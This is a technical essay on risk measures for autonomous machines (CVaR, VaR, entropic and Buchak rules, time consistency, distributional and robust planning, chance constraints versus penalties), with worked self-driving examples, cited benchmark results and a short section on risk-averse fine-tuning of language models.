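To motivate the axioms, Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes each robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the harm the robot may do. *R* is the size of the deposit. Monotonicity means that the agency can't reasonably demand a larger deposit for robot X than for robot Y if X does less costly harm in every kind of weather. Subadditivity means that the joint deposit for two robots running at once shouldn't exceed the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails.

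Mean plus variance can break the monotonicity requirement. Suppose one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 under four equally likely disturbances, and a second costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same disturbances. With *c* = 1, the first scores 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 and the second scores 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375, so the robot picks the second, even though it never costs less than the first and sometimes costs more. This happens because the formula penalises any spread, including spread caused by unusually low costs. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance doesn't fix the problem. If one slow pass in 100 costs nothing instead of 10, the average falls to 9.9, but the standard deviation is about 1, so the score rises from 10 to about 10.9.

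VaR can penalise diversification. Suppose a delivery robot has to move a fragile load worth 100, each trip has an independent 4 per cent chance of destroying whatever is on board, and β is 0.05. Sent in one trip, the load has a VaR of 0, because a loss is less likely than β. Split equally between two trips, it has a VaR of 50, because the chance of losing at least one half is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 per cent. A robot that minimises VaR would therefore send the whole load in one trip. CVaR favours splitting the load, since it is 80 for the single trip and 51.6 for the two trips together.

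Majumdar and Pavone also construct a case in which VaR at β = 0.3 favours an option with a 20 per cent chance of costing 10 billion, because that option costs 0.01 less in other outcomes. They see a precedent for reform in banking, where the Basel Committee, which sets international standards, moved from VaR to CVaR for market risk in its 2014 guidelines.

CVaR, the average and the worst case all satisfy the six axioms. So does any weighted mixture of CVaRs at different values of β, and a theorem that Majumdar and Pavone take from finance shows that no other rule does. The axioms therefore tightly restrict the form of the rule, but they don't settle how cautious it should be. They permit anything from the average, which is indifferent to risk, to the worst case, which would keep a car from ever leaving the garage.

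Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the degree of caution from people. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) fitted CVaR to the choices of 792 people in a two-stage gambling game. CVaR explained the choices of 40 per cent of them better than the average did, and many of those people had a tail share below 0.2. However, people playing for small rewards may be a poor guide to how a car should treat pedestrians. The fitting procedure also didn't allow a tail share below 0.1.

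Majumdar and Pavone doubt that the two axioms on adding costs apply to low-level control. A humanoid robot may incur one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from its target, but it can't perform those tasks separately, so there is nothing to diversify. Rockafellar notes that positive homogeneity is also contested. Majumdar and Pavone defend it on the grounds that scaling costs only changes their units. But doubled costs can also describe two cars with the same software that always fail together, in which case the axiom requires a double collision to count as exactly twice a single one. The entropic measure violates the axiom. At λ = 10,000, it gives 13 for two fast passes with independent risks and 53 for two that always fail together. A regulator worried about faults shared across a fleet might see this violation as an advantage.

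### Caution in the costs or in the rule?

Choosing the lowest entropic value is the same as choosing the lowest average of exp(*Z*/λ), so the rule is a form of expected utility that gives large costs disproportionate weight. Expected-utility theorists normally represent caution this way: for someone who dislikes risk, losing a second 100 hurts more than losing the first. On their view, if passing the van fast seems wrong, the designer has set the wrong cost for a collision and should correct it and keep averaging. Majumdar and Pavone object that adjusting costs until the behaviour looks right soon becomes "cost function hacking".

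The theorists insist on the average mainly because of the independence axiom, the principle that circumstances in which two options lead to the same result shouldn't affect the choice between them. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate the axiom.

| Option | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
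| C | 90% | – | 10% |
| D | 89% | 11% | – |

Most people prefer A to B, and many of them also prefer C to D, but no set of utilities can produce both preferences. Let *u*₀, *u*₁ and *u*₅ be the utilities of winning nothing, one million and five million. A and B share an 89 per cent chance of a million, which cancels out, so preferring A to B means that 0.11*u*₁ is greater than 0.10*u*₅ + 0.01*u*₀. C and D share an 89 per cent chance of nothing, which also cancels out, so preferring C to D means that 0.11*u*₁ is less than 0.10*u*₅ + 0.01*u*₀.

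A review of Lara Buchak's book, also titled *Risk and Rationality*, lists three possible responses: call the preferences irrational, redescribe the outcomes, or give up expected utility. Redescribing the outcomes means treating ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million as worse than simply ending up with nothing. This is less natural for a machine because it has no regrets of its own, although its owner may regret the choice.

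The economist Menahem Yaari gave up expected utility in 1987. In his "dual theory", money counts in proportion to its amount and the rule reweights the probabilities instead. CVaR has this structure. The philosopher Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality*, defends a more general theory, in which both utilities and a risk function *r* matter. She holds that a rational person may care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as how bad its worst outcome is. Her formula starts from the worst outcome and works upwards:

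value = *u*(worst) + Σ *r*(probability of doing at least as well as the next outcome) × (gain in utility from reaching it)

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) is lower than *p*, for example *r*(*p*) = *p*², possible improvements count for less and the person is cautious. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, work through the Allais choices using *p*² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes. The table also shows these choices under the average and two tail rules. Higher values are better here, so CVaR is the average over the lowest 5 per cent of prizes.

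| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 1.09 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Buchak, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 1 | 0.9901 | 0.02 | 0.0121 |
| CVaR, β = 0.05 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Half average, half CVaR | 1 | 0.945 | 0.10 | 0.055 |

Buchak's rule reproduces the common pattern. CVaR alone picks A but rates C and D equally, because both leave you with nothing in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Combining CVaR with the average reproduces the pattern. With *p*², Buchak's rule roughly doubles the weight of a rare collision. For the van, it gives costs of 4.0 for Fast and 3.2 for Medium, so it favours Medium.

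A rule can match common preferences and still be wrong, and the independence axiom matters in practice for a machine. Suppose the car must reach a level crossing before it gets to the van. On one trip in ten the crossing is closed, and the car turns back with a loss of 600 whatever speed it had planned. The closure has no bearing on how to pass a van. The average still ranks Fast first, but CVaR at 0.05, which favoured Medium, now favours Slow. Its values for the whole trip are 635 for Fast, 602 for Medium and 600 for Slow. The closures fill nearly all of the worst 5 per cent, so a ten-second delay at the van no longer affects the result, while a collision still does. An expected-utility theorist would call that a malfunction. Buchak could reply that the trip as a whole has become riskier, and that a rational agent may take this into account. That reply is more persuasive for a person deciding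 how to live than for a car deciding how fast to drive. The car would also prefer Medium again once it found the crossing open, and so would reverse its own plan.

Buchak's rule gives different answers depending on how finely one divides the outcomes, so she requires people to apply it to everything they care about. Thoma and Weisberg argue that the rule then no longer accounts for the example that motivated it. Someone guaranteed a million still faces illness, lawsuits and luck, and they represent this uncertainty with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 0.2, on a scale where the million is worth 1. Under *p*², B then beats A by 0.900 to 0.887, while C still beats D, so the rule ranks the options as expected utility does. Making the rule more cautious doesn't restore the example, because D overtakes C before A overtakes B. A smaller standard deviation does, but Thoma and Weisberg consider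 such confidence about the rest of one's life implausible. They also consider *p*² extreme, since it means refusing an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

### For whom does the machine choose?

A self-driving car takes risks on behalf of people who may disagree about which risks are acceptable. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that the right attitude to risk depends on whom the machine acts for. If it acts for its user, it should reflect the judgement of someone facing that one choice. Reasonable people are often cautious in a single choice, so the machine should be cautious too, or let the user set how cautious it is. If it acts for the designer or the regulator, the relevant decision covers every car at once. Each car should then choose the option with the best average outcome, because that almost certainly gives the best total across all the cars.

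The van example shows how much the viewpoint matters. Each value in the table is the CVaR, at β = 0.001, of the total cost of a number of passes, divided by that number.

| What the rule is applied to | Fast | Medium | Slow | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 2,000 | 103 | 10 | Slow |
| 10,000 independent passes | 11.4 | 4.5 | 10 | Medium |
| 10 million independent passes | 2.2 | 3.1 | 10 | Fast |
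| 10 million passes, all collisions caused by 1 software release in 100 | 201 | 13 | 10 | Slow |

With enough independent passes, good and bad luck even out, and even a very cautious rule agrees with the average. A regulator who applies CVaR at 0.001 to the whole fleet would then let every car pass fast, which illustrates Thoma's point numerically. In the last row, the expected number of collisions is the same, but the cars share a fault, and its effects don't even out however much they drive. The argument for following the average across a fleet therefore depends on the assumption that its cars fail independently.

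An expected-utility theorist can be just as cautious about shared faults by assigning a mass failure a greater disutility. Both sides still have to decide whether to count harm per pass or across the fleet, and how bad a mass failure would be. These two decisions then matter more than the dispute over the rule. The first is complicated by the question of responsibility. Thoma points out that it seems unfair to hold users responsible for a choice that they didn't design and that makes sense only when judged across the fleet. The pedestrian behind the van has had no say in either decision.

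## What changes when the risk builds up over many decisions and is learned from data?

In the level-crossing example, a car that ranked its options by CVaR, the average cost over the worst share β of outcomes, planned to pass the van slowly but preferred medium speed once it found the crossing open. Such reversals can happen in any task with more than one decision, and preventing them has a drawback. Learning from data adds a separate difficulty, because CVaR depends on the outcomes that appear least often in training data.

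### A plan that reverses itself

Suppose a delivery van blocks the street on one trip in ten. The car can wait for the van to move, which carries a penalty of 10, or try to edge past. Edging past carries no penalty four times in five, but one time in five the car gets stuck and has to back out, for a penalty of 30. Trips without a blockage carry no penalty. The designer has set β at 0.1.

Before the trip, waiting means a 10 per cent chance of losing 10, so its CVaR is 10. Edging past means a 2 per cent chance of losing 30, so its CVaR is (0.02 × 30) / 0.1 = 6, and the car plans to edge past. At the van, the chance of losing 30 by edging past is 20 per cent. Every outcome in the worst tenth is now a loss of 30, so the CVaR of edging past rises to 30 and the car switches to waiting.

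| Measure | When | Wait | Edge past | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, β = 0.1 | Before the trip | 10 | 6 | Edge past |
| CVaR, β = 0.1 | At the van | 10 | 30 | Wait |
| Average | Before the trip | 1 | 0.6 | Edge past |
| Average | At the van | 10 | 6 | Edge past |
| Worst case | Either | 10 | 30 | Wait |

The car has learned nothing that its plan didn't already allow for, and the reversal can leave it worse off. Suppose a detour has a loss of 8 on every trip. The car takes the street because its plan has a CVaR of 6, but then it waits at the van, which raises the CVaR of the whole trip to 10. The detour would have been better by the car's own measure.

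An interpretation in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) helps to explain this. The opponent behind CVaR can multiply probabilities by at most 1/β in total across all the steps of a trip. Here that factor is 10, which is just enough to make the blocked street certain, so the chance of getting stuck stays at 20 per cent. If the car recalculates at the van, the opponent gets another factor of 10 and can make getting stuck certain too.

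*Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that the only risk measures that avoid such reversals, called time-consistent measures, are those that repeat a one-step measure at every step. The average, the worst case and the entropic measure are time-consistent because repeating them gives the same number as applying them once to the total. CVaR is time-consistent only at the extremes, where it becomes the average or the worst case.

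### Ways of keeping to one plan

The simplest remedy is to fix all the machine's choices in advance. According to *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), which deals with planetary rovers, navigation software for field robots has relied on CVaR to find cautious paths rather than policies. Following a fixed path prevents a robot from reversing its plan, but also from using what it discovers on the way.

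Andrzej Ruszczyński's *Risk-averse dynamic programming for Markov decision processes* (2010) nests the measure instead. The planner works backwards from the end of the trip and applies the measure again at each step. By the time it evaluates the street, it has already calculated that the car will wait at the van, so it gives the street a value of 10 and takes the detour. The calculation needs only the current state, as it does for the average.

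The drawback of nested measures is that their caution accumulates. Chow and colleagues describe them as very conservative because they allow the worst to happen at every step. With β at 0.05, such a measure treats a disaster that requires ten independent misfortunes in a row, each with a 5 per cent chance, as certain, although its probability is about 1 in 10 trillion. At β = 0.001, a nested measure makes the car pass every parked van slowly, however many passes it plans for, whereas CVaR applied to the total of 10,000 independent passes favours medium speed. The level of caution can also depend on how often the software replans, since each new decision can give the opponent another factor of 1/β.

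Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 how to keep the original objective, the CVaR of the total. Their method adds the running total of costs to the state. For a fixed trial threshold *t* in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, the planner then only has to minimize an ordinary average, that of the amount by which the total exceeds *t*. It solves this problem for each *t* and chooses the best one, which is 0 in the example. If the car still uses *t* = 0 when it reaches the van, it compares averages of 6 and 10 and edges past as planned.

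The running total can take any value, so the planner has to solve the problem for a continuous range of states. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, report that researchers have considered this inefficient in practice. The car can also behave strangely, because once the running total has passed *t*, every further unit of cost counts the same and the car chooses by the plain average. A car that has already had a bad trip therefore stops being cautious, which is hard to justify to the pedestrians it meets later.

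Chow and colleagues tried to make the calculation easier by adding the tail share to the state instead of the running total. When the opponent multiplies a branch's probability by some factor, the tail share on that branch is multiplied by the same factor. In the example, β starts at 0.1 and the opponent makes the blocked street ten times as likely, so the car reaches the van with a tail share of 1. It then uses the average and edges past. Because the tail share always lies between 0 and 1, a computer can cover the range with a finite set of values. The method also gives plans for every starting β at once, and they used it to plan paths on a grid with thousands of positions.

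Eight years later, Hau and colleagues showed that the method of Chow and colleagues can give wrong answers. In their counterexample, restated here with costs instead of rewards, the machine has an even chance of starting in a place where it has no choice and incurs a cost of 90. Otherwise it chooses between a certain cost of 100 and a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing with probability 0.6. At β = 0.5, the certain option gives a CVaR of 100 and the gamble gives 114, so the best achievable value is 100. The method gives 96, which no plan can achieve.

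The error arises because the calculation fixes the opponent's distortion before it picks the machine's best reply. If the opponent makes the machine certain to reach the place where it has a choice, the tail share there rises to 1 and the gamble looks attractive, with an average of 60. The opponent therefore stops at a probability of 0.6. A real machine has to settle on an action first, so the worst case is the worst for that action.

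A finer grid doesn't remove the error. The decomposition is still correct for calculating the CVaR of a fixed plan, and a similar one works for choosing plans by VaR. Several later papers had relied on the faulty version, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles. The running-total method is unaffected, so a designer who wants the CVaR of the whole trip can still use it, though it requires a lot of computation.

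### Learning the whole distribution

All these methods assume that the planner knows the probabilities. Reinforcement learning usually estimates only the average future cost of each action, which isn't enough to calculate CVaR. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the range of possible costs as well. One common version works like this:

1. For each action, a neural network gives ten numbers, its estimates of the 5th, 15th, and so on up to the 95th percentile of the total future cost.
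2. The machine acts, pays the cost of that step and reaches a new situation.
3. The software adds the cost just paid to each of the ten numbers for the best action in the new situation. The ten sums serve as a sample of what the total may turn out to be.
4. It then adjusts each original number with a lopsided penalty. For the 95th percentile, an estimate that is one unit too low incurs a penalty of 0.95, and one that is a unit too high incurs 0.05. The estimate settles where 95 per cent of the sums lie below it.

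The average of all ten numbers is an estimate of the expected cost, and the average of the two highest numbers is an estimate of CVaR at 0.2. If the software recalculates at every step and picks the action with the lowest CVaR, it can reverse its plans, as the car did at the delivery van.

Ten percentiles also do not capture rare events. A fast pass of the parked van ends in a collision once in 10,000 times, so all ten numbers are zero even if the network learns them perfectly. The estimated average is 0 instead of 2, and the estimated CVaR at 0.2 is 0 instead of 10. In this case, the distributional method does worse than a plain average learned from enough data.

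In *RiSE-Drive*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026) used percentile estimates in a driving planner. They replaced only the part of DrivoR, an existing camera-based planner, that scores candidate paths. For each of 64 candidates, the new part predicts the outcome under four ways the scene could develop and estimates ten percentiles of the outcome. A candidate's score is half its average outcome plus half its CVaR at 0.2, minus a small penalty if the four predictions disagree.

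The planner and the original DrivoR were compared on three benchmarks. NAVSIM-v1 plays out a planned path for a few seconds in recorded traffic that doesn't react to it. The hard part of NAVSIM-v2 tests a planner on difficult scenes and then on artificial variations of them. In HUGSIM, the planner drives continuously through reconstructed streets. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Benchmark | Score | DrivoR | RiSE-Drive |
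|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM-v1 | Overall | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| | Avoiding at-fault collisions | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| | Progress | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| NAVSIM-v2, hard scenes | Overall | 48.3 | 51.3 |
| | Progress, varied scenes | 70.0 | 68.7 |
| HUGSIM | Overall | 35.7 | 39.5 |
| | Route completed, all scenes | 49.8 | 50.1 |
| | Route completed, easy scenes | 80.9 | 76.5 |

The loss of progress is small on NAVSIM and larger on HUGSIM's easy scenes, which gave the least reason for caution. Most of the improvement came from predicting consequences further ahead and in more detail, and little came from the risk-sensitive ranking. Zhao and colleagues added their components one at a time to a simplified DrivoR, which raised the overall NAVSIM-v1 score from 91.9 to 94.2. The ranking, added last, contributed 0.3 points. On the hard scenes, it contributed 0.7 points of the 5.7-point gain.

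These benchmarks don't test very rare events. A collision score of 99.5 means an at-fault collision in at least one scene in 200, and the planner's tail is the worst fifth of outcomes over four imagined futures. The results support using CVaR against fairly common failures in difficult traffic, but they provide little evidence about a collision that happens once in 10,000 passes.

### Learning from the worst few

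Other methods adjust the policy directly, without estimating the distribution. The software runs a batch of complete trips, or episodes, and makes the actions in the better ones more likely. To minimise CVaR, it learns only from the worst fraction β of each batch. In a batch of 400 episodes, that means 20 at β = 0.05 and four at β = 0.01.

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) found a worse problem, which they call "blindness to success". In their test maze, the agent loses 1 point per step, up to 32 in total, and earns 16 for reaching the target. The short route passes a guard post that is occupied one time in five, and when it is, the guard takes an average of 32 points. The short route has the better average score, but the long route has the better CVaR at 0.05.

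At times during training, the standard CVaR learner took the long route in up to half of its episodes. Those episodes were never among the worst 5 per cent, the only ones it learned from, so the route's success did not affect its training. In most batches, the worst episodes were all ones in which it wandered without meeting the guard or reaching the target, and lost exactly 32. Because the losses were identical, they provided no basis for favouring one action over another, and learning stopped.

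A larger batch doesn't help. Greenberg and colleagues proved that if a quarter of a policy's outcomes share the same worst value, a learner with batches of 400 and β = 0.05 has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of escaping that policy within a million training steps.

Their remedy separates dangerous conditions from bad behaviour. Training starts with β at 1, so that the learner sees its successes, and lowers β to the target over the first 80 per cent of training. The simulator also produces dangerous conditions more often than they would occur naturally, and the software reweights those episodes to correct for their extra frequency. The maze required both parts. The learner settled on the short route when only β was changed gradually, and it failed to learn the long route when only the extra danger was added. The method requires a training environment whose dangers the designer can control.

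Greenberg and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated car that had to follow an erratic driver closely for 30 seconds. The driver in front chose an action 20 times per episode, with a 0.2 per cent chance of an emergency stop each time. The new method reduced the CVaR cost at β = 0.01 by 28 per cent. It kept a longer distance and had none of the rare accidents of a learner that optimised the average cost. The standard CVaR learner had a worse CVaR than the average-cost learner, so a cautious objective can produce a less safe car if the training method can't optimise it well. Emergency stops occurred in about 4 per cent of episodes, which is far more often than most drivers meet one.

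### Tail measures in language models

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied the gradual schedule to text. Developers commonly adjust language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. A scoring model trained on people's preferences rates each reply, and the language model learns to raise its average rating, so very good replies can offset a few vile ones. Chaudhary and colleagues first trained on whole batches of replies, then gradually narrowed the training to the lowest-scoring ones, which come mostly from hostile prompts.

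They tested two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on continuing film reviews in a positive tone and toxic comments harmlessly. With GPT-2, cautious training beat standard training by the widest margin on the most negative prompts, and it also scored better on average across all prompts.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model that takes the tail share as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it is without retraining it. They compared it with models that each had a fixed tail share. The table gives the average score over the worst 20 and worst 80 per cent of replies, and higher is better.

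| Tail share in training | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On harmlessness, the most cautious fixed model scored better in both columns. On film reviews, caution raised the score of the worst replies but lowered the broader average by 0.10. That loss may be chance, because film scores varied by about 0.2 between training runs. Stating the desired tail share in an untrained model's prompt achieved little, with a harmlessness score of 0.98 for the worst 20 per cent.

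The main results come from a model with only 70 million parameters, although Liu and colleagues also tested one with 8 billion. The tail shares are large here too. At β = 0.1, a one-in-a-million catastrophic reply gets at most ten times its ordinary weight. Automatic scoring models also determine what counts as harm, so training on the worst scores can't correct for harms those models fail to detect.

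### When the probabilities themselves are wrong

CVaR gives no protection against a danger to which the software assigns zero probability. Distributionally robust planning closes this gap by preparing for the worst case among a set of probability distributions that might be true. The designer defines this set, known as an ambiguity set.

Designers can define the set using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Within a distance of 0.1 metres, the opponent can move all of the probability for an obstacle's position by 10 centimetres, or 5 per cent of it by 2 metres. It can therefore put an obstacle where the software had ruled one out. But the designer has to guess the size of the set, and if that size is fixed, the system is equally cautious whether its view is clear or confusing.

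*DRO-EDL-MPC* (Ham and Ahn, 2025) uses the car's perception to set the size of the set of distributions that the planner considers. A neural network estimates an obstacle's position and spread, and how uncertain both estimates are. The planner then considers the worst distribution in a set to which the network gives 90 per cent probability. The result is an ordinary safety margin around the obstacle, equal to half the range of plausible average positions plus about 1.8 times the largest plausible spread.

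Each method ran 100 times in the driving simulator CARLA, with a stationary obstacle and a CVaR limit at β = 0.1. The familiar case used a car as the obstacle, and the network's training data included cars. The unfamiliar case used a motorcycle, which was absent from the training data, and a laser scanner mounted at a different height.

| Method | Familiar: arrived | Familiar: collided | Unfamiliar: arrived | Unfamiliar: collided |
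|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single position estimate | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| CVaR | 93% | 0% | 72% | 28% |
| CVaR with fixed Wasserstein set | 29% | 0% | 65% | 2% |
| Ham and Ahn's adaptive set | 100% | 0% | 95% | 2% |

With CVaR alone, the car collided in 28 runs because the method made no allowance for errors in the network's predictions, which were unreliable in the unfamiliar case. The fixed Wasserstein set prevented most of those collisions, but in 71 of 100 runs in the familiar case, the car neither hit anything nor reached its destination. Ham and Ahn attribute this to excessive caution and constraints that no path could satisfy. With their own method, the car arrived every time in the familiar case, but it stayed about 5 metres from the obstacle's centre, compared with 2.6 metres using the single estimate, so it needed a wider road.

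Putting a motorcycle in front of a network trained only on cars is a good test of how it handles unfamiliar objects, but the motorcycle appeared in every unfamiliar run, so it wasn't a rare event. A hundred runs are also too few to measure rare collisions. By the same calculation as for the 5,000 clean passes, no collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of about 3 per cent.

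*DRCC-LPVMPC* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its ambiguity set from recorded differences between where the car's motion model predicted it would be and where it went. In simulations of a 1:43 scale racing car passing obstacles, a standard controller kept an average clearance of 2 to 3 millimetres, equivalent to about 8 to 14 centimetres for a full-sized car. When random position errors of up to 5 millimetres were added, it crashed in all 40 trials. The robust controller kept an average clearance of 15 to 35 millimetres without those errors, depending on a penalty weight that the designer sets. With the errors, it passed every obstacle in the run that the paper illustrates. Each calculation took about 10 milliseconds, compared with 5 for the standard controller.

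The standard controllers in this comparison had almost no margin, so the comparison can't show whether a fixed margin of 2 centimetres would have worked as well. Fang and colleagues argue that it wouldn't, because a controller with a hard boundary finds no solution once an error has pushed the car across that boundary. However, their simulated position errors never exceeded 5 millimetres, so the simulations didn't include the rare, large errors that a robust method is meant to handle.

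## When is a limit on harm better than a price on harm?

A designer can change how a machine weighs bad outcomes, but can also forbid actions that carry too much risk. Engineers often treat such a limit as fundamentally different from a price on harm, which is the penalty harm receives when the machine averages over outcomes. In the van example, a limit and a suitable price lead to the same choice. They lead to different choices when circumstances change, when the options involve awkward trade-offs, or when no action meets the limit.

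### One choice, two routes

A chance constraint has the form

minimise expected cost, subject to P(collision) ≤ δ

The planner discards every action whose estimated collision probability exceeds δ, then chooses the remaining action with the lowest cost. With δ set to 5 in 100,000, it chooses Medium.

Multiplying both collision harms by anything from about 1.6 to 70 also selects Medium, just as multiplying the collision probabilities does. A flat surcharge per collision, λ, can match any cap:

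| Limit on collision probability | Surcharge with the same effect | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100,000 or higher | below 13,750 | Fast |
| from 2 to just under 10 in 100,000 | 13,750 to 345,000 | Medium |
| below 2 in 100,000 | above 345,000 | Slow |

Mathematicians call a surcharge that reproduces a limit a Lagrange multiplier.

The price matches the cap only in the situation the designer used to set it. Suppose the designer multiplies the harms by 4, so that Fast costs 8 and Medium 3.4. If a passenger in a hurry then triples the cost of each second, Medium rises to 9.4 while Fast stays at 8, so the car passes fast. The cap would still rule that out. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) makes the general point that a large penalty for failure can't guarantee a bound on its probability. Whether urgency should justify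 more risk is a separate question, and the answer may differ between a passenger who is late for a film and one who is bleeding.

A limit on harm doesn't protect better against bad estimates than a price does. When the estimates are half the true values, the limit allows Fast. A system that instead multiplies the harms by 10 and compares averages still chooses Medium until the estimates are more than six times too low.

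### Finding the right price

A constrained Markov decision process applies the limit to a whole sequence of decisions:

minimise E[total cost], subject to E[total harm] ≤ *d*

Learning software can search for the multiplier while it trains. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual rule. The software acts under the current surcharge for a while, compares the harm with the limit, and adjusts:

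new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (observed harm − limit))

Suppose the software simulates batches of 100,000 passes with a limit of five collisions per batch. The surcharge, λ, starts at zero, rises by 2,000 for each collision above five and falls by 2,000 for each one below. Suppose also that fast batches always produce ten collisions and medium ones two. The car passes fast at first, and λ rises to 10,000 and then 20,000. The car then switches to medium speed, and λ falls to 14,000 and then 8,000, when the car speeds up again. It keeps switching speeds in a repeating cycle of eight batches, three fast and five medium, which averages exactly five collisions per batch.

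That mixture has the lowest expected cost of any policy that meets the limit on average, about 2.7 against 3.1 for always choosing Medium. But no surcharge can specify it, because at 13,750, where Fast and Medium have the same expected cost, the car has no reason to choose one of them three times in eight. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the right surcharge, or multiplier, gives the same optimal value as the limit, provided that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. But *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that the set of policies that are optimal under that multiplier differs from the set that solves the problem with the limit.

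Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible between them. Choosing at random between the two moves available at each step solves the task, but no fixed weighting of rewards ensures that the robot learns to do so. They therefore keep updating the multiplier after training, while the robot works, and prove that its behaviour then meets the requirements in the long run. If the designer stops the updates, the robot keeps whichever policy it had then, which may violate the requirements.

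Mixing, or choosing between actions at random, is hard to defend in autonomous driving. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, identifies driving as a field where random choices raise problems of accountability and explanation. If a car injured a pedestrian during a fast pass, few companies would want to explain that it had chosen the pass at random.

Without mixing, there may be no price that works. Suppose medium speed delays the car by 9.6 seconds instead of 3. The cap of 5 in 100,000 still selects Medium, whose expected cost of 9.7 is just below that of Slow. But if the designer multiplies the harms by less than 5, Fast has the lowest expected cost, and if the multiplier is above 5, Slow does, so no multiplier selects Medium. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a smooth version in which the task is to minimise cos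 *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin *x* at or below one half. The solution is π/6. With a price on sin *x* below 1, the minimum is instead at π/2, which breaks the limit, and with a price above 1 it is at 0, which is stricter than necessary. A price is sure to work only when the problem is convex, which roughly means that each further reduction in harm costs at least as much as the one before.

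### What a limit adds and what it loses

A limit is stated in units of risk, so someone outside the company can dispute a figure like "5 in 100,000" and compare it with the record. They can hardly do that with a surcharge of 20,000. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a price also makes it easy to relax a requirement unnoticed, because lowering a coefficient looks like routine tuning.

Penalties for harm are also harder to set than limits. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of that target, though they acknowledge that a finer search might have found one that worked. A self-adjusting multiplier met the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes tested, and reached 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 74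 per cent for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. Penalties also don't carry over between tasks. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest tested penalty multiplier that preserved at least three quarters of the software's unpenalised reward was 1 in one simulated environment, 10 in two and 30 in two more.

However, a cap on the probability of a collision ignores how severe the collision would be. A cap of 5 in 100,000 forbids a 6 in 100,000 chance of scraping a mirror but permits a 4 in 100,000 chance of killing somebody. Setting separate caps for different outcomes helps. Ono and colleagues give the example of a small passenger aircraft whose user accepts a 1 per cent chance of missing a scheduled stage of the flight, but only a 1 in a million chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

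A limit can also turn a small change in estimated risk into a large jump in expected cost. Suppose the estimated risk at medium speed rises from 4.9 to 5.1 in 100,000, just over the limit. The car switches to Slow, and its expected cost jumps from about 3.2 to 10. A price also makes the car switch at some point, but only where the two options are equally good. If the sensors are noisy, a car near the limit may keep changing its speed for no good reason.

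A limit alone does not make a planner reduce risk that is already below it. If the planner minimises only delay, it will accept any risk up to the limit to save a tenth of a second. It is usually better to put a price on harm as well, as in the van example, where the limit rules out Fast and harm still counts in the average for the remaining options. Ramirez and colleagues recommend limits for non-negotiable requirements, and prices for preferences and for quantities with no meaningful threshold. A designer who can state a tolerable probability of injury seldom has to choose between the two, because the planner can apply a limit and still price the remaining risk.

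### Splitting a risk budget

A limit for a whole journey has to become limits for single steps before most planners can use it. If the chance of a collision over 100 steps may be at most 1 in 1,000, the simplest rule allows 1 in 100,000 per step. It relies on Boole's inequality:

P(at least one collision) ≤ P(collision at step 1) + … + P(collision at step 100)

The planner then turns each allowance into a distance. If the error in the car's position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, keeping the chance of crossing a line to 1 in 100,000 requires a margin of 4.26 standard deviations, or 85 centimetres. If a single step could use the whole budget, it would need a margin of only 62 centimetres. These margins depend on how well the bell curve describes errors that large, for which there is little data.

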